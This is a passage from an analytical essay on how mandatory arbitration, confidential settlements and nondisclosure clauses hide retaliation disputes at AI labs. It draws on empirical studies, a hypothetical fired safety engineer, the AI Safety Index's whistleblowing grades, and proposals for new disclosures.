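That makes 571,300 claims. She then used Colvin's finding that 56 per cent of employees had to arbitrate and 44 per cent did not. If only the 44 per cent had brought these claims, the others should have had 56/44 times as many, or about 727,000. But some people sue despite signing an arbitration agreement. If everyone had sued at the same rate, 56 per cent of the claims, or about 320,000, would have belonged in arbitration. Subtracting the 5,126 arbitrations from each estimate leaves between 315,000 and 722,000 "missing" claims. By this estimate, employees who had to arbitrate filed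 fewer than two of every 100 expected claims.

The result depends heavily on which court claims are included. Group wage claims make up most of Estlund's total, but a retaliation claim usually involves one person, so the table applies her method with and without the group wage claims.

| Court claims included | Expected arbitrations | Share actually filed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuits only | 14,700–33,500 | 15–35% |
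| Federal and state lawsuits | 124,000–282,000 | 2–4% |
| Federal and state lawsuits, plus group wage claims | 320,000–727,000 | 1–2% |

The 195,000 state lawsuits account for the entire gap between the first two rows, and that figure is the least reliable in the calculation. Mark Gough, who estimated it for Estlund, took the 5.9 million civil cases filed in state courts in 2013 and assumed that 3.3 per cent were employment cases, the same share as among civil trial verdicts in 2005. But state courts handle huge numbers of debt and eviction cases that almost never go to trial, so employment cases are probably a much smaller share of filings than of verdicts. The true figure could therefore be well below 195,000, although Estlund thinks the estimate is more likely to be too low because it leaves out California and four other jurisdictions.

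A weaker form of her conclusion still holds. Even if the expected number of claims is estimated from federal lawsuits alone, employees who had to arbitrate filed at most about a third of that number. It is much less certain that they filed only one or two of every 100 expected claims.

### Do the missing claims settle early?

Defenders of arbitration reply that employers resolved many of the missing disputes before anyone filed a claim. Some companies make arbitration the last step of a process that begins with an ombudsman or a mediator, and Estlund accepts that this could explain some of the gap. She doubts that it explains much, partly because companies that adopted arbitration later may have wanted mainly to block class actions.

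Disputes that could go to court also settle before anyone files, so early settlement explains the gap only if it is much more common when the employee has to arbitrate. If the first row of the table is closest to the truth, employers would have to settle an extra two-thirds or more of the disputes early, which is possible. If the second row is right, they would have to settle at least 24 of every 25, which is very hard to believe.

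Employers have some reason to settle early, since they usually pay the arbitrator's fees. But in Colvin's data the fee averaged $11,070 in cases that ended in an award, which is trivial for a large company. An employee who can't threaten a public trial also has less to bargain with.

Surveys of lawyers provide more direct evidence that claims disappear. Colvin and Gough surveyed 1,256 lawyers for *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation* (2014), a report sponsored by an endowment of the main trial lawyers' association. According to Estlund, such surveys suggest that experienced employment lawyers accept only about one in ten potential clients, even among those who can sue. In *Employment Lawyers and Mandatory Arbitration* (2016), Gough found that lawyers took clients with arbitration agreements at half the rate of clients who could go to court. He also found no sign that low-paid workers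 or small claims were getting a hearing in arbitration instead, though its defenders had predicted this as one of its main benefits.

If lawyers accept half as many clients, filings might fall by about half, but that cannot account for a fall of 98 per cent. The rest could come from early settlements, employees who never call a lawyer, or an overestimate of court claims. Neither an early settlement nor an abandoned claim leaves a public file, so the difference matters little to an outsider trying to learn what happened at an AI lab.

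### What California makes providers publish

Most of these outcome studies rely on data published under California Code of Civil Procedure section 1281.96. The law requires arbitration providers operating in the state to publish data on consumer cases, which here include employment cases under agreements the employer wrote. The AAA includes such cases from the whole country.

The published data include the names of the employer and the arbitrator, when the case began, when and how it ended, the amounts claimed and awarded, and the fees and who paid them. They also have a field for the employee's salary range, but the parties often leave it blank. The data omit the employee's name, the arbitrator's reasons and the legal basis of the claim.

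If Joan's case went to the AAA and settled, a researcher who searched for her company might find a row showing that an employee had claimed $900,000 and that the case had settled after 11 months. The row would not show that the claim was about retaliation or involved a safety test, so it would look the same as a row for a dispute over an unpaid bonus.

The same limits apply to a search for any AI company. A match would show that someone had started an arbitration against it, and several matches might show which arbitrators it used most. A blank result would be much weaker evidence, because the company might use a different legal name in its contracts or a provider that doesn't report. Estlund notes that many providers do not comply with the law. Horton found that 58 per cent of the employment agreements he collected named the AAA and 15 per cent named JAMS, so a search of those two would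 miss some employers. It would also miss every dispute that settled before anyone filed.

### Retaliation claims on their own

None of these outcome studies isolates retaliation claims. Colvin could not, because the California data omit the legal basis of each claim. Whistleblowers might do better or worse than the average claimant. They often have a dated written complaint, which helps prove the connection to the firing. But the employer can usually point to a performance problem, and an arbitrator may find it hard to judge a technical warning about an AI model.

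The U.S. Labor Department, where SOX complaints have to start, counts retaliation complaints separately. Its annual figures show how many complaints ended in a settlement, a dismissal or a withdrawal, but not what the employer paid or what the employee promised to keep quiet about.

If the parties settle a SOX complaint while it is before the Department of Labor, the department must approve the agreement. An official therefore reads the terms and can object to a clause that would stop the employee from reporting to the government. Settlements in private arbitration normally get less scrutiny. But if the employee moves the case to federal court, the department's figures record only that the complaint left the agency, not any later settlement.

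## Whether private outcomes weaken deterrence

A company that punishes an employee for objecting may have to pay her, and other people may find out. Mandatory arbitration and confidential settlement can lower both risks, so in theory they weaken deterrence. How much they weaken it depends mostly on how badly publicity would hurt the company.

### What it costs to fire Joan

A company's expected cost of retaliation has two parts. The first is the chance that the employee brings a claim, multiplied by the average payment if she does. The second is the chance that the dispute becomes public, multiplied by the damage to the company's reputation, which might lose it recruits, customers or investors.

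Suppose a well-funded lab is deciding whether to fire Joan Keller, the hypothetical safety engineer, and publicity about the firing would cost it $20 million. The numbers in this example are invented, but halving the chance of a claim under arbitration reflects Gough's finding that lawyers took clients with arbitration agreements half as often as clients who could sue.

| | Public litigation | Arbitration and sealed settlement |
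|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 30% | 15% |
| Average payment per claim | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected payment | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance of publicity | 20% | 2% |
| Reputational loss | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected reputational loss | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Total expected cost | $4.18 million | $460,000 |

Privacy cuts the lab's expected cost by $3.72 million, and $3.6 million of that comes from the lower chance of publicity. If Joan's objection would cost the lab $2 million by delaying a release, firing her saves it money only if disputes are private. The payments hardly affect the decision, since $180,000 is less than many labs pay an engineer in a year.

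The result depends on two guesses: the size of the reputational loss and how well arbitration keeps a dispute secret. If publicity cost the lab only $500,000, firing Joan would have an expected cost of $280,000 in public and $70,000 in private, so it would save the lab money either way. Secrecy is uncertain because an employee can still file a public complaint before arbitration. With the original reputational loss, if 10 per cent of private disputes became public instead of 2 per cent, the expected private cost would rise to $2.06 million, slightly more than the lab would save by firing her.

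Deterrence also depends on someone at the lab doing the arithmetic. A manager who is angry with Joan may not do it, and the settlement will probably come out of someone else's budget.

### What her colleagues learn

Joan's firing may also affect whether anyone objects next time. Suppose ten of her colleagues notice that the company has cut short the tests on its next model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 89 per cent. If what happened to Joan lowers each person's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance drops to 40 per cent.

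An employee's colleagues will probably know that she objected and lost her job, however the dispute ends. If she settles confidentially, they won't find out that the company paid her, and may conclude that objecting only gets people fired. But publicity can discourage people too. Colleagues who watched her lose at trial after three years without work might be even less willing to speak. Secrecy makes employees more timid only if the outcomes it hides are better than they would have expected. That these outcomes are better is a guess, but a plausible one, because most claims settle and settlements usually include some money.

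Research on workplace safety offers some indirect support for the idea that public outcomes encourage other workers to report. Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that after a regulator issued press releases, whistleblower tips rose significantly at similar facilities. Those workers had seen a regulator act, though, which is probably more encouraging than seeing a colleague file a lawsuit.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

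The best evidence that publicity about one employer changes how others behave comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began telling local newspapers and trade publications about its larger fines. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, treated the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same area and industry.

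After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces within about three miles, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of a study by Johnson. By comparison, an ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Slides from a talk by Johnson (2022) show smaller improvements as far as 50 kilometres away, and larger ones in places with strong local newspapers.

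Employers seem to have worried mainly about their own workers. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave organised workers something to bargain with.

These studies measured deterrence, because they tracked the behaviour of employers who were not in the news themselves. But OSHA's releases described violations that a government inspector had found and fined, while a retaliation complaint gives one side's account, which other labs may dismiss. AI engineers also seldom have a union, although those with rival job offers can pressure an employer by leaving.

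### Laws that let employees talk

California, New Jersey and Illinois were the first states to stop employers from using broad nondisclosure agreements to hide misconduct. Their laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. Several groups of economists have since compared companies in states with such laws to companies elsewhere.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied press coverage from 2018 to 2021. After the laws passed, the business press published more articles about companies headquartered in the three states, and the articles were more negative and cited employees more often. Coverage of subjects such as legal trouble and social responsibility increased, while financial news did not change. This pattern fits the explanation that the laws caused the increase, because they dealt with misconduct. Investors also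 reacted more strongly to the negative articles.

If those results apply to AI labs, contracts affect both the chance of publicity and the harm it does to the lab. The results probably apply best to the largest companies, because the extra coverage went only to companies that already received a lot of attention, and mostly to those with large workforces. Meta fits that description, but a lab with 80 employees may not. A private lab also has no publicly traded shares that could lose value, though it may worry about how its next investors will react.

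Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, to study the same three laws. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the results. Average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mostly at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent, and reviewers hid less about who they were, presumably because they feared retaliation less.

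The contracts may not explain all of this. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation for speaking out, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr. Some reviewers may have written more freely because the law made it harder to punish them. The study also measures what employees said, and a company can receive worse reviews without treating anyone better.

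*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, found significantly more OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers in states that had restricted nondisclosure agreements. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026) found that workplace safety improved in those states and employers filled vacancies faster. However, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025) found that employers did not improve their safety measures after negative Glassdoor reviews. Negative reviews may do little if no inspector follows them up.

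The companies in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) look more like AI labs. The paper covers more than 50,000 venture-backed American startups from 2014 to 2022. After a state weakened nondisclosure agreements for sexual harassment, startups based there hired about 8 per cent fewer women than startups in other states. The decline was largest for junior women and at small or mostly male companies. After the federal Speak Out Act of 2022, hiring of women fell by about 14 to 15 per cent in the remaining states.

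The same startups promoted more women and lost more male managers. Those managers tended to move to lower-paid jobs, so some had probably been pushed out. The companies behaved as if harassment had become more expensive. Some seem to have removed likely offenders, while others avoided hiring people who might complain. An AI lab that feared publicity could similarly turn down applicants who ask a lot of questions about safety.

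### Complaints that only a regulator sees

A complaint can also change a company's behaviour without reaching the newspapers. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied companies whose employees had complained to OSHA, which handles Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints for the Labor Department. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample was 317 publicly listed companies with complaints from 2003 to 2010. For at least two years after the year of the complaint, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than other companies.

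In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde explains that managers learn from a complaint that the SEC may look at them more closely. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* notes that OSHA must pass these allegations to the SEC, so the managers had reason to worry.

Companies that draw complaints may be at an unusually bad point and about to improve anyway. Wilde also measured accounting and tax practices, not whether the companies stopped retaliating. But if his explanation is right, a retaliation claim can have some deterrent effect as long as a regulator learns of it. In an ordinary arbitration, nobody passes the claim to a regulator, so the employee would have to do it herself.

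Rewards for whistleblowers seem to deter fraud as well. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes research by Berger and Lee, who used a score that estimates how likely a company is to be committing accounting fraud. Between 2008 and 2010, scores fell by 12 per cent at companies exposed to state whistleblower laws. At companies not previously exposed to them, scores fell by up to 22 per cent after the Dodd-Frank Act took effect. An AI lab's managers might respond similarly to reports about investor disclosures, but neither study shows how they would respond to a complaint about a shortened safety test.

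### The price of silence

Defenders of confidentiality can use the same arithmetic as its critics. If Joan goes public, the lab loses $20 million and she receives none of it. If she settles confidentially, she receives part of that money. If employees could get the full $20 million each time they brought a claim, retaliation would have an expected cost of $3.4 million even with sealed settlements, not far below the $4.18 million in the public case. The money would also go to the people the lab had wronged.

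Some lawyers who represent employees oppose limits on secrecy because they expect settlements to shrink, or stop altogether, if companies cannot buy it. One of them, Areva Martin, has asked whether the Fox News host Bill O'Reilly would have paid a reported $32 million to settle a harassment claim without a promise of silence. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) quotes Martin and others who expected the same.

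The study then tested those predictions on more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles. It compared the sexual harassment and sex discrimination claims covered by California's SB 820 with other employment cases, before and after the law took effect in January 2019. Filings fell by 8 to 12 per cent, from about 90 a month. The share of cases lasting 18 months or more rose by one to five percentage points, from 40 per cent. The study found no sign that the parties fought harder.

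The researchers could not see what companies paid, so they asked lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a definite answer, only one thought employees had lost bargaining power, in perhaps a tenth of cases. These answers are impressions, and rising jury verdicts may have hidden a loss of bargaining power. SB 820 also let companies pay for confidentiality before anyone filed a claim, so some of the missing cases may have settled that way.

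*The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (Bullock and Hersch, 2024) reports more filings and fewer settlements in New Mexico after a similar law took effect. That supports the critics, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that the state provides little data. The American Arbitration Association had only 17 employment cases there in more than four years, and only four of its 2019 cases came before the law took effect.

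The Los Angeles results make it hard to believe that ordinary employers will refuse to settle without secrecy, but an AI lab might be different. An employer accused of harassment usually has little left to hide once the complaint is public. A lab may still be hiding test results that customers and regulators would want to see, and it might pay much more to keep them private.

Deterrence also depends on when the employee promises to keep quiet. If high payments for silence are supposed to discourage retaliation, a company should not be able to get much of that silence for free at hiring, as Joan's employer did.

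### Privacy and the next job

Some employees would choose secrecy even if they were paid nothing for it. The lawyer Gloria Allred has written that many victims do not want their family, co-workers or future employers to know what happened. Employees who sue may also look quarrelsome to the next company. AI safety is a small field, and an engineer who sues one lab could reasonably worry that the others will hear about it.

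SB 820 lets employees keep their identity secret, but that might not help someone in Joan's position. If only six people ran a lab's biosecurity tests and one left in March, anyone who followed the company could work out who she was.

Silence can also damage a career. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, signed an agreement in 1998 and then could not tell interviewers why she had left a well-known company so suddenly. A lawyer told Engstrom and colleagues that clients had the same difficulty ten years after settling. Before SB 820, companies rarely sued over breaches, but employees feared that they would. Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta, in which the company claims $50,000 per breach, suggests that this fear is sometimes justified.

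### Speed and trade secrets

Law firms that advise AI companies make a more technical case for arbitration. Goodwin's *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026) warns that the other side in a lawsuit can demand training data, model designs and algorithms. JAMS has special rules for AI disputes under which qualified experts examine such material in a secure setting. Goodwin says these rules resolve disputes in months, compared with nearly three years for an average federal civil case. It advises companies to review the arbitration clauses in their employment contracts as well as their commercial ones.

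A fast decision might get a fired safety engineer her job back before the lab releases the model. But ordinary employment arbitration has not been reliably faster than court, even in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's data.

The trade secrets argument is stronger when publication would be dangerous. Joan's evidence might include test questions about making a pathogen, which a judge, a lab and a whistleblower should all want to keep from the public. Courts can keep evidence secret too. In Goodwin's own example, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a training dataset but required the other side to keep it under seal. If anything, judges may agree to secrecy too easily. For Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project*, researchers reviewed 300 protective orders, which limit what parties may do with each other's documents. In more than three-quarters of the cases, the judge approved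 the parties' request without substantial changes.

A lab takes some risk by trusting a court's seal, since a leaked dataset cannot be recalled. That is a good reason to seal the dataset or the test questions, but not to hide that the lab fired an engineer six weeks after she objected to a release.

### Chosen silence and required silence

New York tried to respect employees' wishes by allowing a discrimination settlement to hide the facts only if the employee prefers confidentiality. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a policy brief based on the Los Angeles study, calls laws like this "phantom reform". An employer can refuse to settle unless the employee declares that she prefers confidentiality. If an employee signs that declaration to get $400,000, nobody reading it could tell whether she wanted privacy or needed the money.

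An employee's interest in privacy and a company's interest in her silence require different promises. If the employee wants privacy, she can keep quiet without promising anything, and she needs only the company's promise not to talk about her. The company needs her promise only if she might want to speak. A law could therefore protect her privacy by enforcing the company's promise while leaving her free to speak later if she changes her mind.

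This would leave her unable to sell her silence. Someone who prefers a larger payment to the freedom to speak would be worse off, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that voiding contracts between consenting adults looks paternalistic. The best reply is that other people also have an interest in what she knows, including colleagues who may face the same manager. This reply is strong when the facts concern a danger to the public, but much weaker when the dispute is about an unpaid bonus.

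### Hiding the amount but not the facts

SB 820 lets companies keep the settlement amount secret but not the facts of the claim, and the amount may be most of what they want to hide. Bill Sailer, a lawyer at the chip company Qualcomm, told Engstrom and colleagues that "once there's a number, it starts to set a market". The researchers think this compromise may be why SB 820 disrupted so little.

The law can keep private settlements from hiding the facts only if it covers every clause that might hide them. New Jersey banned nondisclosure agreements for discrimination, retaliation and harassment claims in 2019. A Penn State study described by Legal Dive found that employers' lawyers became more likely to recommend non-disparagement clauses instead. The state's supreme court later ruled that such a clause cannot stop an employee from talking about harassment she experienced, according to JD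 Supra.

Disclosing the facts of Joan's case would expose the lab to most of the reputational damage from firing her. Hiding the settlement amount would do little to reduce that damage, because customers and regulators care more about the shortened test than about her payment. But her colleagues would know only that she objected, that the lab fired her and that the case settled, not whether she received $5,000 or $500,000. The amount may be the most useful fact for someone deciding whether to make the next objection.

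A company could publish a range instead of an exact sum, or at least the number of retaliation claims it has settled. Maryland's 2018 law required employers with 50 or more workers to tell a state commission how many sexual harassment claims they had settled, how many involved the same accused employee and how many settlements included a nondisclosure clause. If AI labs reported similar counts for retaliation claims, Joan's colleagues would not learn what she received, but they would know that the lab had paid people who objected.

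## What outsiders can infer about AI labs from an incomplete record

None of the main AI labs publishes how many retaliation claims it has received or settled, so outsiders have to rely on lawsuits, leaks and news reports. If they find nothing about a lab, it may never have punished anyone for raising a concern, or it may have done so and kept every dispute private. Its employees may also be too frightened to raise concerns at all.

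### Two labs with different visibility rates

The visibility rate is the share of actual retaliation disputes that leave a record outsiders can find. Nobody knows the rate for any lab, because calculating it requires a count of the hidden disputes. Hypothetical rates can still show how badly a list of public cases can mislead.

Suppose Lab A and Lab B are the same size. Lab A has had 10 disputes, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming public because the lab sends nearly all employment claims to arbitration. Lab B has had four disputes, each with a 50 per cent chance of becoming public because the lab lets employees sue. On average, outsiders will find one case at Lab A and two at Lab B. Anyone who ranks the labs by public cases will conclude that Lab B is worse, although Lab A had more than twice as many disputes.

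Luck can make the ranking more or less accurate. If each dispute becomes public independently of the others, Lab B has more public cases than Lab A about two times in three, and Lab A has more about one time in seven. Lab A has a 35 per cent chance of having no public cases.

### How many disputes a clean record can hide

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Suppose a lab's disputes follow it, with an average of D in the period, and a share v becomes visible. The visible disputes then also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of Dv, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−Dv).

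By the usual 95 per cent standard, outsiders can rule out any value of D that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent when D × v is about 3, so a clean record is compatible with any average D up to about 3 / v, where v is the visibility rate.

| Visibility rate | Disputes compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|
| 50% | up to 6 |
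| 20% | up to 15 |
| 10% | up to 30 |
| 2% | up to 150 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and a lab with no public cases may well have had no disputes. A clean record is also some evidence of good behaviour, though how much depends on the share of disputes that become public. If 10 per cent do, a lab with one dispute has a 90 per cent chance of having no public cases, and a lab with ten disputes has a 35 per cent chance. If 50 per cent do, those chances fall to 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence against ten disputes.

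The calculation assumes that disputes are independent, which they often aren't. If a lab fires five people over the same objection, one lawsuit may reveal all five firings, or five settlements may hide them all. If every dispute at a lab involved a group of five, a clean record at a 50 per cent rate would be compatible with six groups, or 30 people.

It also assumes one visibility rate for every kind of dispute. After the November 2026 SpaceX ruling, which Seyfarth Shaw summarised for employers, retaliation claims tied to alleged sexual harassment can stay in court in the western states. Claims about a shortened safety test usually cannot. If a lab has four harassment-related disputes with a 50 per cent visibility rate and 20 safety disputes with a 5 per cent rate, outsiders would find about two harassment cases and one safety case, and would mistake harassment for the lab's main problem.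 Severity could also affect visibility, because a lab has more reason to pay for silence when the facts are bad, although such facts also attract reporters.

Disputes can also take years to become public, so recent years will tend to look cleaner than they were. Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams in 2017, and the dispute became public in 2025. Changes in the law can instead make later years look worse by comparison. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Grassley tried in late September to fast-track the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by unanimous consent, and that the bill was still pending in November. If it passed, more claims would stay in court, so a jump in public cases the next year would not show that labs had begun to retaliate more.

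Even a complete count of disputes would overstate how many employees a lab had retaliated against, because some employees who sue are wrong about why they lost their jobs.

### How a safety scorecard handles the gaps

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's seven outside reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. Five of the companies also completed a survey.

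The governance grade is based on four indicators, three of which concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. To assess the policy's quality, the institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10. To assess treatment, it lists known incidents. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Policy quality | Incidents or practices listed | Governance grade |
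|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No retaliation reported since summer 2025 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Two British tribunal claims, a U.S. lawsuit and earlier dismissals | C− |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Firing of an executive who had opposed a planned feature; earlier exit agreements | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | Wynn-Williams's dispute; earlier unlawful contract terms | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | A leak about staff data | F |
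| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Dismissal of an employee who had reported a sexual assault | D− |
| Mistral | 0.5 | None found | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None found | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | None found | F |

The index treats missing information in two ways. A company that discloses nothing about an item of its policy gets zero for it. But the institute's description of a good track record includes no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months and few public leaks, because the company resolves problems internally. A lab that arbitrates every dispute and pays for confidentiality in every settlement could meet both conditions. The three companies with no known incidents still failed, though reviewers disagreed about them. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

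None of the 29 items or the survey's 16 whistleblowing questions covers arbitration, but the index does consider nondisclosure terms. One item is whether the policy includes a statement that nondisclosure agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A survey question covers clauses in employment, separation and settlement agreements that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. Anthropic answered that it has no such clauses. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. These answers affect the policy score, but the institute does not use them to adjust the list of incidents.

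That list depends on where employees work. Google's entry includes two cases from British employment tribunals, where an employer generally cannot force an employee into arbitration instead. A company that behaved the same way but had only American staff might have a shorter entry. The list also misses some public cases. Meta's entry does not mention the retaliation lawsuit by Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, although it had been public for about nine months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. A narrow focus on AI can't explain the omission, since one of the Google cases concerns a sales manager's behaviour.

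Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. That seems fair, but a company whose former employees all obeyed the same kind of clause would lose nothing on this indicator.

### The clause at Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful. An episode at Google DeepMind later in 2026 illustrates the risk of that assumption.

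Google scored 9 out of 10 in the index for stating that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes answers to the previous survey, in which Google DeepMind apparently said that its clauses restricted only public disclosure and explicitly left employees free to go to regulators.

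In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just left DeepMind, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for the disclosures British whistleblowing law protects, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Another former employee, Sofia Liguori, described the same restriction to the BBC. Some current staff then checked their contracts and found it too.

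A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also stopped applying it to new hires after they leave, but it has not changed existing contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees want the company to remove the clause from existing contracts too.

Google's survey answer may have been accurate, because another document could contain the exception, and British law voids a clause to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure. But nobody could have learned from the 9 out of 10 that some researchers had signed a lifetime ban on criticism, and some of those researchers seem to have learned of the ban only when they checked.

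### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

On July 30, 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, began asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI's was public at the time, according to WIN (2025), a whistleblowing network that backed the campaign. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that one company, which has not been named publicly, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

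Anthropic has since published a policy, and OpenAI has updated its own. The other seven companies in the index have not published theirs in full. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A second policy, which covers breaches of the law and other company rules, remains internal.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders find its weaknesses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Publishing a policy can also raise a company's score without changing how the company treats anyone. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave Anthropic 2.44 overall and zero for making its policy accessible. A year later, the company had 5.7 overall and full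 marks for accessibility.

A policy is also weak evidence that employees trust it. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one anonymous insider expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI therefore also asks companies to publish outcomes each year, including retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who left after reporting. None of the major labs does so. One reason may be that, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), major AI companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Publishing a policy is an easy way to avoid a low ranking, but publishing outcomes could embarrass the company.

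### What a court case can add

Even with a complete count of disputes, outsiders could not tell who was right in any of them. A court case sometimes lets them judge, because it can produce sworn testimony, internal documents and a ruling.

If Joan Keller, the fired safety engineer, kept her lawsuit in court, her lawyer could question her managers under oath. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the lawyer could ask for her performance reviews, the managers' messages about her and the log of the shortened test. Suppose the company says it fired her for poor work. Her complaint and the company's denial can't settle whether that is true. Excellent reviews until the week she objected would make the company's explanation look weak, while a formal warning her manager had drafted two months earlier would make it look much stronger.

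In a written ruling, a judge can explain what happened and whether it was illegal. A jury usually gives only a verdict, but the judge may discuss the evidence when ruling on motions before or after the trial.

Such rulings can also help employers. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, told a London tribunal that the company had retaliated against her and made her redundant for reporting a manager. Google said her redundancy was part of a normal restructuring. According to the index, the judge dismissed all three of her claims. If Google had settled confidentially after the press coverage began, readers would know only her accusation.

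Arbitration can produce all of this too, but normally only the parties see it. Courts also reveal less than people might expect, because most lawsuits settle and discovery documents usually stay out of the public file unless someone attaches them to a motion or uses them at trial. Judges also seal sensitive material, such as the OpenAI dataset in Goodwin's example. But a sealed court document is normally still listed on a public docket, and a newspaper can ask the judge to unseal it. Reporters can't request documents from an arbitration they don't know exists.

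### Existing disclosures that could fill some gaps

The SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe "material" pending legal proceedings to investors, but not routine litigation. Anthropic's planned listing would bring it under this rule. Companies can generally leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10 per cent of their current assets, which would be $2 billion for a lab with $20 billion in current assets. If five engineers each claimed $3 million over the same objection, the lab would have to add the claims together, but the total would still be only $15 million.

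The SEC could set a lower threshold for disclosing retaliation claims. But the rule calls for the names of the principal parties, so an employee in a private arbitration might find her name in a public filing. A company could also avoid disclosure by settling before the filing date, because the rule covers pending cases.

A second source will be the yearly information on SB 53 reports that California's attorney general must publish from January 2027. But these figures will cover reports of danger rather than retaliation claims, and because they are combined, they won't show which lab the reports concern. Smaller labs will be missing entirely because the law applies to developers that have used or begun using at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

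Few companies are that large, and each may have only a handful of people whose job is to manage catastrophic risk, so a detailed description of a report could reveal who made it. A lab could also reduce the number of reports to the state by giving few employees that responsibility, or by steering them towards its internal reporting channel. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the second tactic from good management, since a lab that fixes problems quickly will also have fewer reports.

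### New disclosures labs could make

The easiest addition to the public record would be each lab's standard arbitration, nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Publishing them would not reveal any disputes, but it would show outsiders which kinds a lab could keep private and help them guess what share becomes public. If one lab requires arbitration and another doesn't, a lack of public disputes is better evidence at the second lab that few occurred.

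Publishing blank forms raises little privacy concern, because they contain no personal information. The bigger problem is that a lab could publish a mild form and put harsher terms in a stock plan or an individually negotiated agreement. It could also publish only its newest form, which at Google DeepMind would now omit the post-employment ban that remains in existing contracts. To prevent this, the lab would have to publish every version still in force and say how many people had signed something different.

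The law could also give regulators the right to read confidential settlements. An official could then check for clauses that block reports to the government and notice if one lab had settled six similar safety complaints. The public would learn only what the agency chose to publish. An employee who wanted privacy might dislike a stranger reading her agreement, and the law would need to exempt the agreements from public records requests. A company could put the important promises in a side letter, and the agency might lack the staff or interest to look. The Labor Department already reviews settlements of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints pending before it, so the idea is workable at least on a small scale.

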